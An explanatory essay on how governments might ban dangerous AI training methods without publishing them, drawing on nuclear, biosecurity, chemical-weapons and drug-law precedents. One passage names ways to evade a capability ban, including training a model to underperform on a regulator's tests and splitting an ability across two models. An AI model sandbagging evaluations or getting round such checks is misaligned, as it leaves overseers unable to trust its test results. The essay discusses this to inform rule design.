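# Banning dangerous AI training methods without publishing how they work

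## What a ban on a training method has to say, and what it can give away

A ban on a training method is a law or regulation that forbids developers to build artificial intelligence (AI) models in a particular way, whatever they intend to do with the result. Developers need a description of the method to obey the ban, but that description also shows how to use it. More familiar AI rules, which restrict what a system may do or where a company may deploy it, mostly don't have this problem. Governments have faced it with nuclear weapons, controlled exports and inventions of military value, and most of the legal tools for handling it come from those fields.

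### Training runs and training configurations

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. In a training run, a computer sets these numbers by trying some values on examples, scoring the result, adjusting the values slightly to improve the score, and repeating this an enormous number of times. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, defines a training run as any computational process that optimises a model's parameters by gradient-based or other search or learning methods. This definition covers both pre-training, the long first run on large general datasets, and post-training, the later runs that adapt the result.

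Developers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), the number of arithmetic steps it takes. Scher and colleagues estimate that sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost around $500,000 in 2025, would need about a week to perform 10²² FLOP and two years to perform 10²⁴. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

A training configuration is the combination of data, algorithm, training signal, model design and amount of computation used to train a model. The data might be web text, program code or records of people doing a task. The algorithm is the procedure for adjusting the model's parameters, and the training signal is the score that guides those adjustments, such as how well the model predicted the next word or whether a program it wrote passed its tests. The model design determines how the parameters connect. The draft treaty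 uses a similar term, "methods used to create frontier models", which covers architectures, data curation and training algorithms but leaves the amount of computation to separate definitions. A ban on one method should include the amount of computation in the configuration, because a combination that is harmless in a small run may be harmful in a large one.

### Why forbid the configuration

Most prohibitions in AI law target something other than a training method. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) sorts them into bans on a capability (what a system can do, regardless of its use), bans on a use, and bans on an outcome (a specified harmful result). Enforcing a capability ban requires evaluating a system, enforcing a use ban requires policing conduct, and enforcing an outcome ban relies on incident reports and liability. A ban on a training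 configuration applies earlier, when someone starts the training run.

The case for acting so early is that people can easily copy and run a model once it exists. Barnett (2026) estimates in *The Closing Window* that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips to train, but that a single cluster of a few chips can run it afterwards. The weights of the top openly available models take up about one terabyte and fit on a portable drive. A government that orders a dangerous model deleted may therefore be unable to show other states that no copies remain.

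A ban could forbid training dangerous models without mentioning the method, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before the training run. For this reason, Scher and colleagues settled for limits on computation, although they would have preferred to limit training by the abilities of the finished system.

Size is a crude proxy, though, since two runs of equal size can produce models with different abilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2025*, an expert review, describes in its second update how developers remove harmful material from pre-training data to keep a model from acquiring certain abilities. It calls the technique promising, particularly against complex harms such as help with weapons development. If removing data can prevent an ability, adding particular data can presumably help produce one. A government that knew of such data could forbid large runs that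 use it and allow the rest.

That condition is hard to meet because, according to the same update, researchers remain uncertain how particular features of the data and the training process influence the emergence of new abilities. A state that bans a single configuration assumes that it knows more than this about at least one case. If its knowledge is partial, a similar configuration that its scientists never tested may lead to the same result, and the ban will not cover it.

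### What readers learn from the wording

People can follow a rule only if they can tell whether it covers what they plan to do. The legal principle of fair notice holds that a state may punish people only under rules whose content they could have known. Drafters therefore have reason to be detailed, because an engineer deciding whether to start a training run needs to know which data, training signal and size of run the law forbids. But publishing that detail also gives a description of the method to laboratories in countries where the ban doesn't apply.

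A rule's disclosure risk is the extra help its wording could give someone trying to build what the rule bans. The wording can reveal four kinds of information. A drafter should check for each separately, because a sentence that avoids one may still reveal another.

A ban can reveal that the method works. Most research ideas fail, and someone who knows that an answer exists will keep looking after others would have stopped. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a legal study of possible US restrictions, quotes a wartime example from Arvin Quist's history of security classification. Around 1940, physicists in the Allied countries held back a measurement indicating that graphite would make an excellent moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor. German scientists made similar measurements, got them wrong and turned to heavy water, but never obtained enough of it for key experiments.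 One published line about graphite might have corrected their mistake, and so might a law forbidding private persons to build graphite reactors, even if it contained no numbers.

The ingredients of a dangerous training method are often already public, but people haven't thought to combine them. A rule that names two ordinary ingredients together can therefore disclose more than a rule that names a single exotic one.

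A builder who knows how much data and computation a method needs can skip trial runs. The builder can also tell whether a disappointing result in a small experiment means that the method fails or that the run was too small. How much a published figure helps depends on where it came from. Scher and colleagues propose to prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and they acknowledge that nobody knows at what scale particularly dangerous abilities would appear. Their figure is a cautious guess, so a reader learns next to nothing from it about any particular method. A figure that a government had derived from secret tests of one configuration would be far more useful to a builder, although the two would look alike on the page.

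A ban can help a builder by confirming a rumour, even if it contains no new facts. Suppose that a technique has circulated for months in preprints and forum posts, along with two hundred others that lead nowhere. If a ban names it, readers learn that people with access to secret evidence took that one seriously. An agency can give away the same information by denying some rumours and declining to comment on others, since readers can infer that the ones it didn't deny may be true.

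A government cannot take back technical details once it has published them in a ban. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) warns that once critical algorithmic insights reach malicious actors or the public, preventing their use becomes very challenging. A rule that is too exact is therefore harder to correct than one that is too vague, which causes some confusion until the legislature clarifies it.

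### Running, researching and telling

A state can restrict running a training method, researching it, and sharing it with others. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues restricts all three. Article IV prohibits training runs above set sizes. Article VIII covers research that would materially advance work towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) or weaken verification of the treaty. An international technical body sorts this research into "controlled" work, which governments monitor, and "prohibited" work. The article also forbids parties to assist or share prohibited research, including by funding, teaching or publishing it. The drafters wanted the restrictions to be broad enough to cover cases where a company in one country hires an employee in a second who operates chips in a third.

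These acts differ in how visible they are. A large training run needs thousands of chips and the electricity to power them. According to the treaty's own notes, research into a new approach might involve a few people and commonly available hardware. Telling someone about a method requires almost no equipment.

The three acts also differ in law, at least in the United States. Mark and Scher expect that courts would probably uphold a licensing scheme under which developers need approval to train or release models. They are much less confident that courts would uphold classifying research findings. A government ban on speech before it takes place is a prior restraint, and American courts presume that a classic prior restraint is unconstitutional unless the government can show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. If a drafter puts all three acts in one clause, a court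 that strikes down the classification rule could strike down the licensing scheme with it.

The wording of a ban also depends on which acts it bans. A ban on research has to cover small-scale work done before anyone has carried out the forbidden training run, so its text must describe the approach at an earlier and more general stage. Keeping the details of a method out of published regulations does little if the company that discovered it can present them at a conference. It would make just as little sense to forbid people to discuss a method that the law already describes exactly.

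### Method M

A fictional training method can be used to compare drafts of a ban without revealing a real one. Method M combines training signal A with data of type B in a run above compute level C. Suppose government scientists have found that a model trained this way acquires an ability that the state wants nobody to build, and that A has this effect only when combined with B and run above C.

Running Method M means doing a training run that uses A and B at a size above C. Someone could research the method by trying A and B at a hundredth of that size and extrapolating. Telling others about it would include posting the recipe online.

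A vague ban on running it might read:

> No person shall train an AI model by a method that poses an unacceptable risk to public safety.

Nobody can learn the method from this sentence, including people who want to comply with it. A company that uses signal A every day on ordinary data cannot tell whether it is committing an offence. A cautious company may drop harmless work, while a bolder competitor will continue and later argue that the wording did not cover its training run. A court or regulator then has to decide what the ban covers after the model already exists.

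A specific ban might read:

> No person shall carry out a training run that applies training signal A to data of type B and uses more than C FLOP.

An engineer can check a planned run against this sentence in a minute, but it also gives away all four kinds of information. It states the ingredients and the quantity. Because a legislature passed it, readers can also infer that the combination probably works, and any rumour linking A with B is confirmed. Builders can use the figure C as a target, and evaders can use it to see where to stop.

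The drafter can also split the rule between public text and a restricted annex, a part of the rule that has legal effect but that only authorised people may read:

> **Public text.** No person may carry out a training run of more than D FLOP using a configuration listed in the Annex. Anyone planning a run of more than D FLOP must first ask the regulator whether the Annex covers it.
>
> **Restricted annex.** Entry 1: training signal A applied to data of type B, above C FLOP.

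Here D has to be below C without revealing it. If the drafter sets D equal to C, the public text discloses the quantity again. The annex keeps C, so a run between D and C is lawful but requires a question to the regulator. Readers of the public text still learn that the government knows of at least one configuration worth listing, and that alone may prompt some of them to search for it. Advance rulings, the regulator's answers before a run starts, also leak information. A company that submits a run using A and B and is refused, then submits the same run with different data and is approved, learns that B matters. Developers without access to the annex also have to depend on an official's reply, whereas the specific version would let them check their plans themselves.

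### Why the question is live in late 2026

Some recent bills come close to this problem. US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced a bill against superintelligent AI and its "precursors". Casar also wants a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs and builds better AI. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) points out that the existing bill never defines that term. A British bill to prohibit superintelligence will not get government backing, according to *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026). The American bill describes forbidden systems largely by their abilities, so its drafters have not had to name a training method. A narrow ban on self-improvement could bring them closer to naming one, since someone would have to state which practices count. Executive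 Order 14409, published in the Federal Register in June 2026 as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directs US agencies to use a classified benchmarking process to decide when a model's cyber abilities make it a "covered frontier model", although developers take part voluntarily.

### The order of the drafter's decisions

Someone drafting a ban on Method M should first estimate how much a plain, specific version would give away. If competent builders already know everything in it, and official confirmation would add little, the government can publish it. If it would give away a lot, the drafter should look for public wording that covers Method M without describing it. The rule might forbid a result, a purpose or a broad class of methods. It might set a compute threshold, or use a permitted list, which names the allowed methods and forbids the rest or requires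 approval for them.

Restricted text should contain only the details that the public text cannot include, because secrecy makes every later step harder. The drafter then has to put those details in an annex, a served notice (an order delivered to a named company instead of being published), or a technical standard that only licensed operators may read. None of these covers a researcher who discovers Method M independently or an inventor who describes it in a patent application, so the rule also needs provisions for private discoveries. Next, the drafter has to design inspections that don't reveal to the company what the inspectors are looking for, and set out an accused developer's rights to see and contest the text it allegedly broke. The drafter also has to decide who may read the restricted text, who pays for guarding it, and what date or event will end the secrecy.

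## Judging how much the wording would help a builder

To judge a draft's disclosure risk, a drafter should count only help that a builder could not find elsewhere. This means listing what is already public, working out what a capable builder still lacks, and checking how much of that the draft would supply. The drafter should assume that the builder has experienced engineers, enough chips for a run above C and no intention of obeying the law, but lacks the recipe for Method M. Someone without chips can do little with the recipe, and a laboratory that already has it learns nothing from the ban.

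### What the builder already has

The search should cover papers, patents, code repositories and conference talks. For Method M, cleared staff would look for signal A, data of type B and runs near size C, first separately and then together. The joint search matters more because the combination may be the only secret. According to Zhang and Henderson's *AI "Born Secret"?*, the US government made this argument in 1979 when it sued *The Progressive* magazine over an article on the hydrogen bomb. The government argued that the facts were public but nobody had disclosed them together.

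The drafter uses that list to work out what the builder still needs to produce a working model. The gaps may include any of the four kinds of information that a ban can reveal: proof that the method works, its ingredients, the quantities, and which rumours are true. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an expert committee that advises the US government, has considered a similar question about research papers. Its *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012) lists four attributes that may justify restricting a paper: the research creates a risk of substantial harm, the harm could come soon, countermeasures are inadequate, and misuse would take little further information and only readily accessible skills, technology and materials. The board left open whether a paper must have all four, and allowed that one could be decisive.

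The drafter then notes which gaps each phrase in the draft fills. The specific ban on Method M fills every gap.

The same wording can help a builder a lot or very little, depending on what builders already know. Suppose that three laboratories have published papers showing that A, combined with B above C, produces the dangerous ability. Any competent builder has read them, so a ban that names the combination adds only an official opinion that the papers are right. If instead only nine people in one company and two officials know about the combination, the same ban would give every foreign laboratory a result that it might not have reached on its own for years.

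Between these two cases, a published paper might describe a small run with A and B by researchers who never noticed anything dangerous. Anyone can find the method by searching, but thousands of other methods are just as easy to find, and a ban that names A and B would point builders to that paper. A drafter who stops after finding A and B in print would underestimate how much the ban would reveal.

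### Comparing the two risks

Specific wording also prevents accidents, since a law-abiding laboratory that can't tell what the rule covers may carry out the forbidden run by mistake. A simple test compares the two effects. Let H₀ be the chance that a hostile builder succeeds if the government publishes only vague wording, and H₁ the chance if it publishes the specific wording. Let E₀ and E₁ be the corresponding chances that a law-abiding laboratory breaks the rule by mistake. If a dangerous model does equal harm whoever builds it, the government should publish the specific wording when

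H₁ − H₀ < E₀ − E₁

All four chances must refer to the same period, say the two years after the rule takes effect. The figures below are invented to show the arithmetic.

| | Hostile builder succeeds (vague → specific) | Laboratory errs (vague → specific) | Rise against fall | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danger widely published | 30% → 35% | 10% → 2% | 5 points against 8 | Publish |
| Danger known to a few people | 5% → 25% | 10% → 2% | 20 points against 8 | Withhold |

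In a hundred situations like the first, vague wording would lead to about 40 dangerous models and specific wording to about 37. In a hundred like the second, there would be about 15 with vague wording and 27 with specific wording.

If the harms are unequal, the drafter multiplies each side by the harm expected from that kind of builder. A hostile builder may well use the model as a weapon, while a laboratory that made it by accident might notice and delete it. In the first case, the answer changes to "withhold" if the hostile builder's model is expected to do more than 1.6 times as much harm as the accidental one (8 divided by 5). In the second, it changes to "publish" only if the accidental model is expected to do more than 2.5 times as much harm as the hostile one.

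The test's main weakness is that its inputs are guesses. The first case depends on a margin of three points. A 39% chance of success instead of 35% would reverse the answer, and nobody can tell those two apart. The second case is more reliable, because publishing would be the better choice only if the rise were less than half the estimate. A drafter should therefore trust the test when the two sides are far apart and otherwise treat the result as a tie.

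One reason to break ties in favour of withholding is that a government can't take back what it has published. Withholding may also leave the law-abiding laboratory with less than its original 10% chance of error, because a restricted annex or an advance ruling could prevent some mistakes. The test leaves out two points in favour of publishing, which are that cautious companies abandon harmless research under a vague rule and that it is difficult to punish anyone for breaking one. The test also treats the two risks as separate, although a hostile builder could steal a model that a careful laboratory had made by accident.

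### The Nth Country Experiment

In the 1960s the US government tested how well secrecy protected the design of nuclear weapons. The Lawrence Radiation Laboratory at Livermore, which designed them, asked a few young physicists to design one from public sources. *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* (Frank, 1967) reprints the operating rules, which set the goal of designing an explosive with "a militarily significant yield", with modest effort and without contact with classified information.

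David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had recently finished their doctorates, began working half-time in May 1964. Robert Selden joined in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. They could request computing help and the results of imaginary experiments, but only in writing, through a committee of laboratory staff. Frank, a weapons designer who coordinated the technical questions, wanted to prevent leaks through "raised eyebrows or surprised expressions", according to the National Security Archive (2025), a research institute that publishes declassified documents.

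The team finished after about three person-years of work. It had chosen a plutonium implosion design, partly because it was a more interesting problem, and reported that it could have submitted a simpler uranium design much sooner. Dobson later recalled Frank telling him that the device would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as the Hiroshima bomb. But two Livermore physicists, Eby and Germain, ran the design through computer codes the team did not have, got different numbers, and concluded that confidence in the expected yield was unwarranted.

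The result shows that secrecy about the design did not stop capable people for long. But the experiment was easier than building a bomb. Its rules let the team assume that any material could take any shape, which removed the problems of manufacture and supply. Its cost appendix estimated that a plutonium production facility would cost about $60 million and need several hundred staff. The three physicists were also in the top quartile of American physics PhDs, and Frank doubted that just any three would have succeeded. For AI, the obstacle corresponding to manufacture and supply is computing power, and the amount needed depends on the method. If C is 10²² FLOP, sixteen chips can do the run in about a week, by Scher and colleagues' estimate, so preventing it depends almost entirely on keeping the recipe secret. If C is a thousand times larger, limits on chips can also help prevent it.

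The team compared itself with the wartime scientists at Los Alamos, who had far more people and experience. But the team had a large published literature and "the advantages of knowing that a bomb could be built". Builders would similarly learn from a public ban on Method M that the method can work, even if the ban included none of its ingredients.

Dobson and Selden also kept a record of possible leaks inside the laboratory. In one case, a secretary hurried round collecting notices for a seminar about a particular isotope, apparently because someone had sent them out before they were declassified. The physicists inferred from the commotion that the isotope was important. A regulator could give the same kind of hint by suddenly deleting a guidance page or withdrawing a draft.

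The US Department of Energy still withholds the team's bibliography, although every item in it was unclassified. A list of the useful publications would save a new team much of the searching. The drafter's inventory for Method M is therefore sensitive, even if it links only to public papers, and belongs with the restricted text.

### The bird flu papers

In 2011 two research groups showed how to make H5N1 bird flu, which rarely passes between people, spread through the air between ferrets. Yoshihiro Kawaoka led one group at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, and Ron Fouchier led the other in Rotterdam. Both had US government funding, and they submitted their papers to *Nature* and *Science*. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and specific mutations. This resembles splitting a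 document into public text and a restricted annex, because people with a legitimate need for the full details would still have received them.

The plan failed within months. In February 2012, twenty-two participants met at the World Health Organization (WHO) in Geneva and read both the full and the redacted papers. Their report, reprinted in *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (National Academies, 2013), concluded that redaction was "not viable" for these two papers. Some participants observed that knowledgeable scientists could easily work out what was missing, because the experiments had used no novel methods.

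There was also no way to deliver the details to the right people. A research team had proposed a system about five years earlier, according to Scientific American's *Call to Censor Bird Flu Studies Draws Fire*, but nobody had built one. The Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks* (2013) lists what such a system would have needed: criteria for choosing the information, an organisation to hold it, a way to vet current and future researchers, and penalties for passing it on. Researchers also share early results at seminars and conferences, so some of the information may spread before anyone decides to restrict it.

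CTV News reported that withholding information for security reasons also triggers export-control law, which would have made it impossible to share the redacted data with other countries. Countries where the virus circulated supplied samples under an agreement that promised them a share of the benefits, and officials feared these countries would stop if the United States withheld the results.

The NSABB met again in March 2012 and reversed its advice. It voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's revised paper in full, and 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the data, methods and conclusions in Fouchier's after further revision. Both studies appeared in full in May and June, as CIDRAP reported in *WHO offers some guidance on risky H5N1 studies*. The board had received clarifications from the researchers, new evidence about the virus in nature and a classified briefing, so its reversal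 was not simply a judgment on redaction.

The vote suggests that even experts can disagree about the inputs to the disclosure test. According to the NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the majority concluded that the data were "not immediately enabling", meaning they would not allow misuse in the near term. The minority called the data in Fouchier's paper "immediately and directly enabling". Both groups were specialists who had read the same manuscript and questioned the researchers. Officials estimating H₁ for a training method will probably disagree at least as much.

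An AI rule would avoid some of the distribution problem, because a ban on large training runs concerns only developers with enough chips to carry one out, while flu surveillance needed the details in laboratories around the world. But the missing text may be just as easy to work out if Method M combines ordinary techniques in an unusual way. A government that wants an annex also has to set up a way to share it before it needs to restrict anything. In 2012, the NSABB found no working option between open publication and severe restriction such as classification.

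### How long a training method stays secret

A draft's wording helps other builders less as they get closer to making the same discovery themselves. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, give a rough idea of how fast developers catch up with the best closed models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how many days open-weight models took to reach scores that closed ones had reached earlier. On 3 December 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days. The research group Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months on its index of general capability.

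How far open models lag depends on the test. In cybersecurity, the lag was six to seven months in October 2026, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, so the private figure may better reflect the real gap in ability.

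All these figures measure how long it takes to match a result, and a follower can do that without learning the original method, either by finding another method or by training on the leading model's answers. Outsiders usually can't tell which happened, because the developers of open-weight models keep their training recipes private too. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe that the standard definition of open source requires. A method can therefore stay secret long after its results have become common. It was also secret for some time before the first lag began, since the leading laboratory used it before releasing the model.

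Direct evidence on independent rediscovery is harder to find, since a laboratory that has privately rediscovered a competitor's trick has no reason to announce it. The bird flu papers provide an example from another field. Two groups reached similar results at about the same time by different methods, although they had funding to answer the same question. The German physicists, by contrast, got their graphite measurements wrong, and their whole programme missed something its rivals knew.

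For planning, a drafter might assume that competitors will match the results of a method in commercial use within three to ten months of the first release. That range doesn't apply to a method like M if no company has used it in a product. Without a product to imitate, competitors have less reason to look for the method, so it could stay secret for years, although an engineer who happens to try A on B could discover it next week.

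The result of the test can reverse as related research appears. Suppose that in the second case this research raises the hostile builder's chance under vague wording from 5% to 20%, while the chance under specific wording stays at 25%. Publishing the specific wording would then add five percentage points of risk and still remove eight, so the government should publish it. The estimate should be repeated every few months, with a new literature search each time.

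### AI models as readers of a redacted rule

The WHO participants had human experts in mind when they discussed who could fill in the missing details. A builder can now also give an AI model the public text of a rule, along with a few thousand papers, and ask which configurations the rule probably covers. Zhang and Henderson raise this possibility for nuclear secrets, and suggest that if ordinary people can use models capable of reconstructing them, governments should perhaps rely less on restricting information and more on intervening at later stages. They make a legal argument and did not test whether any model can reconstruct such secrets.

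The closest evidence comes from software security. An October 2026 report, listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page, found that an open-weight model could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. Like a redacted rule, a security fix addresses a danger without explaining how to exploit it.

The comparison with security fixes probably overstates the danger to a well-drafted ban. A security fix contains the exact code that changed, and an attacker can check a guess in seconds by running the program. The public text of the Method M rule contains only a threshold, D, and a reference to an annex. Checking a guess about the annex takes a training run, although a builder could try many combinations at small scale first. Rules that include more context, such as a list of affected industries or a description of the harm, would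 give a model more information for guessing the method.

A government can test its own draft rather than rely on analogy. Staff could give the draft's public text to several strong models, ask each for its twenty most likely configurations, and count how often the combination of A with B appears, then repeat the test without the draft. If the combination appears in 3 of 100 trials without the draft and 40 with it, the draft reveals much of the secret. If it appears in 40 trials either way, the models can find the method without help, and redaction protects little.

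The models must run on isolated government machines, because a question sent to a commercial service could disclose the secret. The test result is only one input to the estimate of H₁, because a builder whose list of twenty guesses includes the right one still has to find out which it is. A draft that passes should be tested again whenever much stronger models appear, including after publication, when the government can no longer change what builders have read.

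## Banning by result, purpose or class instead of by method

When a specific ban on Method M would reveal too much about it, the drafter can instead define the ban by the model the method produces, the aim of the person running it, or a larger family of methods that includes it. A government can publish any of these versions in full, but each covers some people who have done nothing dangerous and leaves gaps that the specific ban would close.

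### Three drafts for Method M

Let Z be the dangerous ability that Method M produces. A ban on the result might read:

> No person shall train an AI model that has ability Z.

This wording reveals nothing about A, B or C, but it does reveal that the government thinks Z is attainable. That matters little if Z is a familiar worry, such as help with making a biological weapon, but a lot if nobody outside government had thought of it. The ban is also hard to obey, since a laboratory that produces Z by accident breaks the law as soon as its model acquires the ability. Someone who wants Z can evade the ban by not testing for it, training the model to do badly on the regulator's tests, or splitting the ability between two models that have it only when they work together. A duty to test would address only the first of these evasions.

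A ban on the purpose might read:

> No person shall carry out a training run intending to produce a model that has ability Z, or knowing that the run is likely to produce one.

A laboratory that produces Z by accident is now safe from prosecution, but the rule no longer deters carelessness. The ban still covers researchers who deliberately build a small model with Z to study defences against it, unless the drafter exempts them. Evading the ban mostly takes paperwork. A builder records a harmless purpose in the project files, and the prosecutor then has to prove a different one.

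For a ban on a class, suppose that A is one of forty training signals in a family F, and that B is one of twelve data types in a category G:

> No person may carry out a training run of more than D FLOP that applies a training signal in family F to data in category G, except under a licence.

F and G allow 480 combinations. A builder who can test ten a month in small experiments would need four years to try them all. If the drafter narrows the class to six signals and four data types, 24 combinations remain, and the search takes about ten weeks. The wide class hides Method M better, but it also makes anyone who uses one of the other 479 combinations apply for a licence. The wide class would give less protection than these figures imply, because a competent builder would start with the most promising combinations. A builder can also evade the ban by finding a route to Z outside F or G.

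The boundaries of a banned class can also reveal the dangerous method. If the methods in the class have nothing in common except a resemblance to that one, an expert may work out which method the drafter had in mind. A category that engineers already use for other reasons is safer, even if it is broader than necessary.

### The general purpose criterion

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993 and took effect in 1997, combines a ban by purpose with lists of named chemicals. Some chemicals used as weapons also have civilian uses. Phosgene and chlorine were both used as poison gases in the First World War, but phosgene is now used to make plastics and chlorine to disinfect water. Banning the substances outright would have closed factories, while banning only a fixed list of weapons would have allowed any new poison invented later.

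Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention counts all toxic chemicals and their precursors as chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". The permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research, protection against chemical weapons and law enforcement. Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion. It covers even poisons that were unknown when the convention was signed in 1993, without describing them.

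The article also requires the types and quantities of a chemical to be consistent with the permitted purpose, which makes purpose easier to prove. An inspector who finds forty tonnes of a nerve agent precursor at a plant that makes a few kilograms of medicine can establish a violation without anyone admitting what the chemical was for.

An annex to the Chemical Weapons Convention lists particular chemicals and families of chemicals in three schedules, which determine what states must declare and what inspectors routinely visit. Schedule 1 is the strictest. It covers chemicals with little or no peaceful use and limits each state to one tonne of them in total. Under the annex, the schedules are not a definition of chemical weapons. Using chlorine as a weapon violates the convention, even though no schedule lists it.

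A version for Method M might read:

> No person shall carry out a training run of more than D FLOP except for a permitted purpose, using data and training signals of types and in amounts consistent with that purpose.

A company that claims to be building a translation tool would then have to explain why it needs so much data of type B. But the test works less well for AI than for chemistry. A chemical plant usually makes a known product, which determines what chemicals it needs. The developer of a general-purpose model can truthfully say it wants the model to be good at everything, and almost any data fits that aim. Toxicity is also a property of the chemical itself, so a laboratory can measure it in advance, whereas the danger of Method M appears only when someone combines its ingredients at scale. The criterion suits specialised models, such as those trained to design proteins, better than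 general ones.

Broad wording can also cover trivial cases, and prosecutors may not always ignore them. The US law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention copies its definition of a chemical weapon. Federal prosecutors used that law against Carol Anne Bond, a Pennsylvania microbiologist who had spread irritant chemicals on the car door, mailbox and doorknob of her husband's lover. The victim suffered a minor burn on her thumb. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court threw out the conviction, holding that Congress had not clearly meant to turn a local assault into a chemical weapons case. Three justices agreed with the outcome but thought the statute plainly covered Bond's conduct.

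### Listing the Novichok agents

Novichoks, nerve agents that Soviet chemists developed from the 1970s, show how a general ban and a list work together. The convention banned them as weapons from the start, but they were not on its schedules, so states had no specific duty to declare them and inspectors did not routinely look for them.

Some governments preferred to keep it that way. Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist who had worked in the Soviet programme, revealed its existence in the Russian press in 1992. The authorities jailed and prosecuted him, then dropped the case in 1994. In 2008 he published a memoir that included chemical structures. In a leaked diplomatic cable from 2009, the US government instructed its delegates not to bring up the book, and to say they were unfamiliar with the subject if someone else did. In 2013 the scientific advisers of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical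 Weapons (OPCW), which administers the convention, reported that they had too little information to comment on whether the agents existed.

In March 2018 attackers used a Novichok agent against the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in Salisbury, England. The OPCW confirmed Britain's identification of the poison, but its public summary left out the name and structure, which went to member states in a classified report. In November 2019 the member states agreed to add four entries to Schedule 1, the first change to the schedules since the convention took effect. Two came from a proposal by the United States, Canada and the Netherlands, and two from a Russian one. The new entries, which took effect in June 2020, covered Novichok families and a separate group of nerve agents called carbamates.

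The entries gave structures and chemical names, but no instructions for making or delivering the agents. Mirzayanov's book had published much of this information eleven years earlier. The listing mainly added official confirmation. Published sources had given conflicting structures for the Novichoks, and readers could now see which families governments took seriously. Under the disclosure test, the 2019 listing probably raised a hostile builder's chances only slightly, and the Salisbury attack had already shown that the agents worked. The same listing in 1997 would have disclosed much more. But the delay meant that the convention's strictest declaration and inspection rules did not apply to these agents for more than twenty years.

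The list soon proved incomplete. After someone poisoned the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny in August 2020, the OPCW found a nerve agent that was structurally similar to two of the new families but absent from the schedules. The general purpose criterion still covered it, but a ban that depended on the list would not have.

An AI regulator could copy this sequence by starting with a general ban and naming methods only after their details become public. Until then, the general ban would have to cover those methods by itself, and the regulator would need a private way to tell inspectors what to look for.

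### "Substantially similar" drugs

US drug law can cover a variant of a banned drug without listing it. In the early 1980s, underground chemists sold slightly altered versions of banned drugs, which were legal until the government listed each one. A 1986 statute extended the strictest controls to "analogues" meant for human consumption. Most courts require an analogue to have a chemical structure substantially similar to that of a listed drug. It must also have a substantially similar effect on the nervous system, or the defendant must have intended it to have one or claimed that it did.

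An equivalent clause for AI could forbid configurations that are "substantially similar" to a listed one and produce a similar ability. A builder then couldn't escape the ban on Method M by changing A slightly. But builders can only make the comparison if the listed configuration is public. Chemists can argue about whether a new powder resembles an amphetamine because they can look up amphetamine. An engineer can't judge whether a design resembles a configuration listed only in a restricted annex. An analogue clause therefore helps a government keep up with variants of a published method, but does little to help it keep a method secret.

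The Supreme Court considered what a defendant has to know in *McFadden v. United States* (2015). Stephen McFadden had supplied "bath salts", stimulant powders labelled as unfit for human consumption, to a shop in Virginia. He had compared their effects to those of cocaine and crystal meth, but argued that prosecutors also had to prove he knew the powders were legally analogues. The trial judge had told the jury that it was enough if McFadden intended people to consume a substance with such effects.

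The Supreme Court held that this instruction required too little. Prosecutors must prove either that the defendant knew the law controlled the substance, even without knowing what the substance was, or that the defendant knew the features that made it an analogue, even without knowing the law. Hiding the business or evading the police can count as evidence of knowledge. The Court added that requiring knowledge reduces the problem of vague wording, which matters for any broad criminal ban.

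The first kind of proof is useful for Method M. If a regulator tells a company that its planned run is illegal and the company proceeds, prosecutors can show that it knew the run was illegal without showing that it knew why. The regulator could give that warning without revealing which part of the configuration was dangerous. In *McFadden*, however, the Court interpreted one drug statute, and both sides could chemically analyze the substances at issue. The case doesn't establish that a court would accept a conviction under a definition that the defendant could never read.

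### The order on gain-of-function research

Executive Order 14292, which President Trump signed on 5 May 2025, restricts "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning work that makes an infectious agent or toxin more harmful or easier to spread. It covers work that could have significant consequences for society and that seeks or achieves one of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen resistant to treatment, widening the range of species it infects, or recreating an extinct one. The order doesn't name pathogens or laboratory techniques. The phrase "seek or achieve" covers both purpose and result, so a laboratory is covered even if its experiment failed or it didn't expect the outcome.

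The order ended federal funding for such research in countries of concern, including China and Iran, and paused it elsewhere until a new policy was ready. The White House science office had 120 days to write that policy but missed the deadline in September 2025. Meanwhile, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, had to apply the definition. In June it told grant holders to check their own projects against the definition by the end of the month. In July, according to news reports in *Science*, it suspended dozens of projects, including studies of tuberculosis. Researchers who study how tuberculosis bacteria resist drugs may need to create resistant strains, so ordinary work in the field can match one of the seven outcomes.

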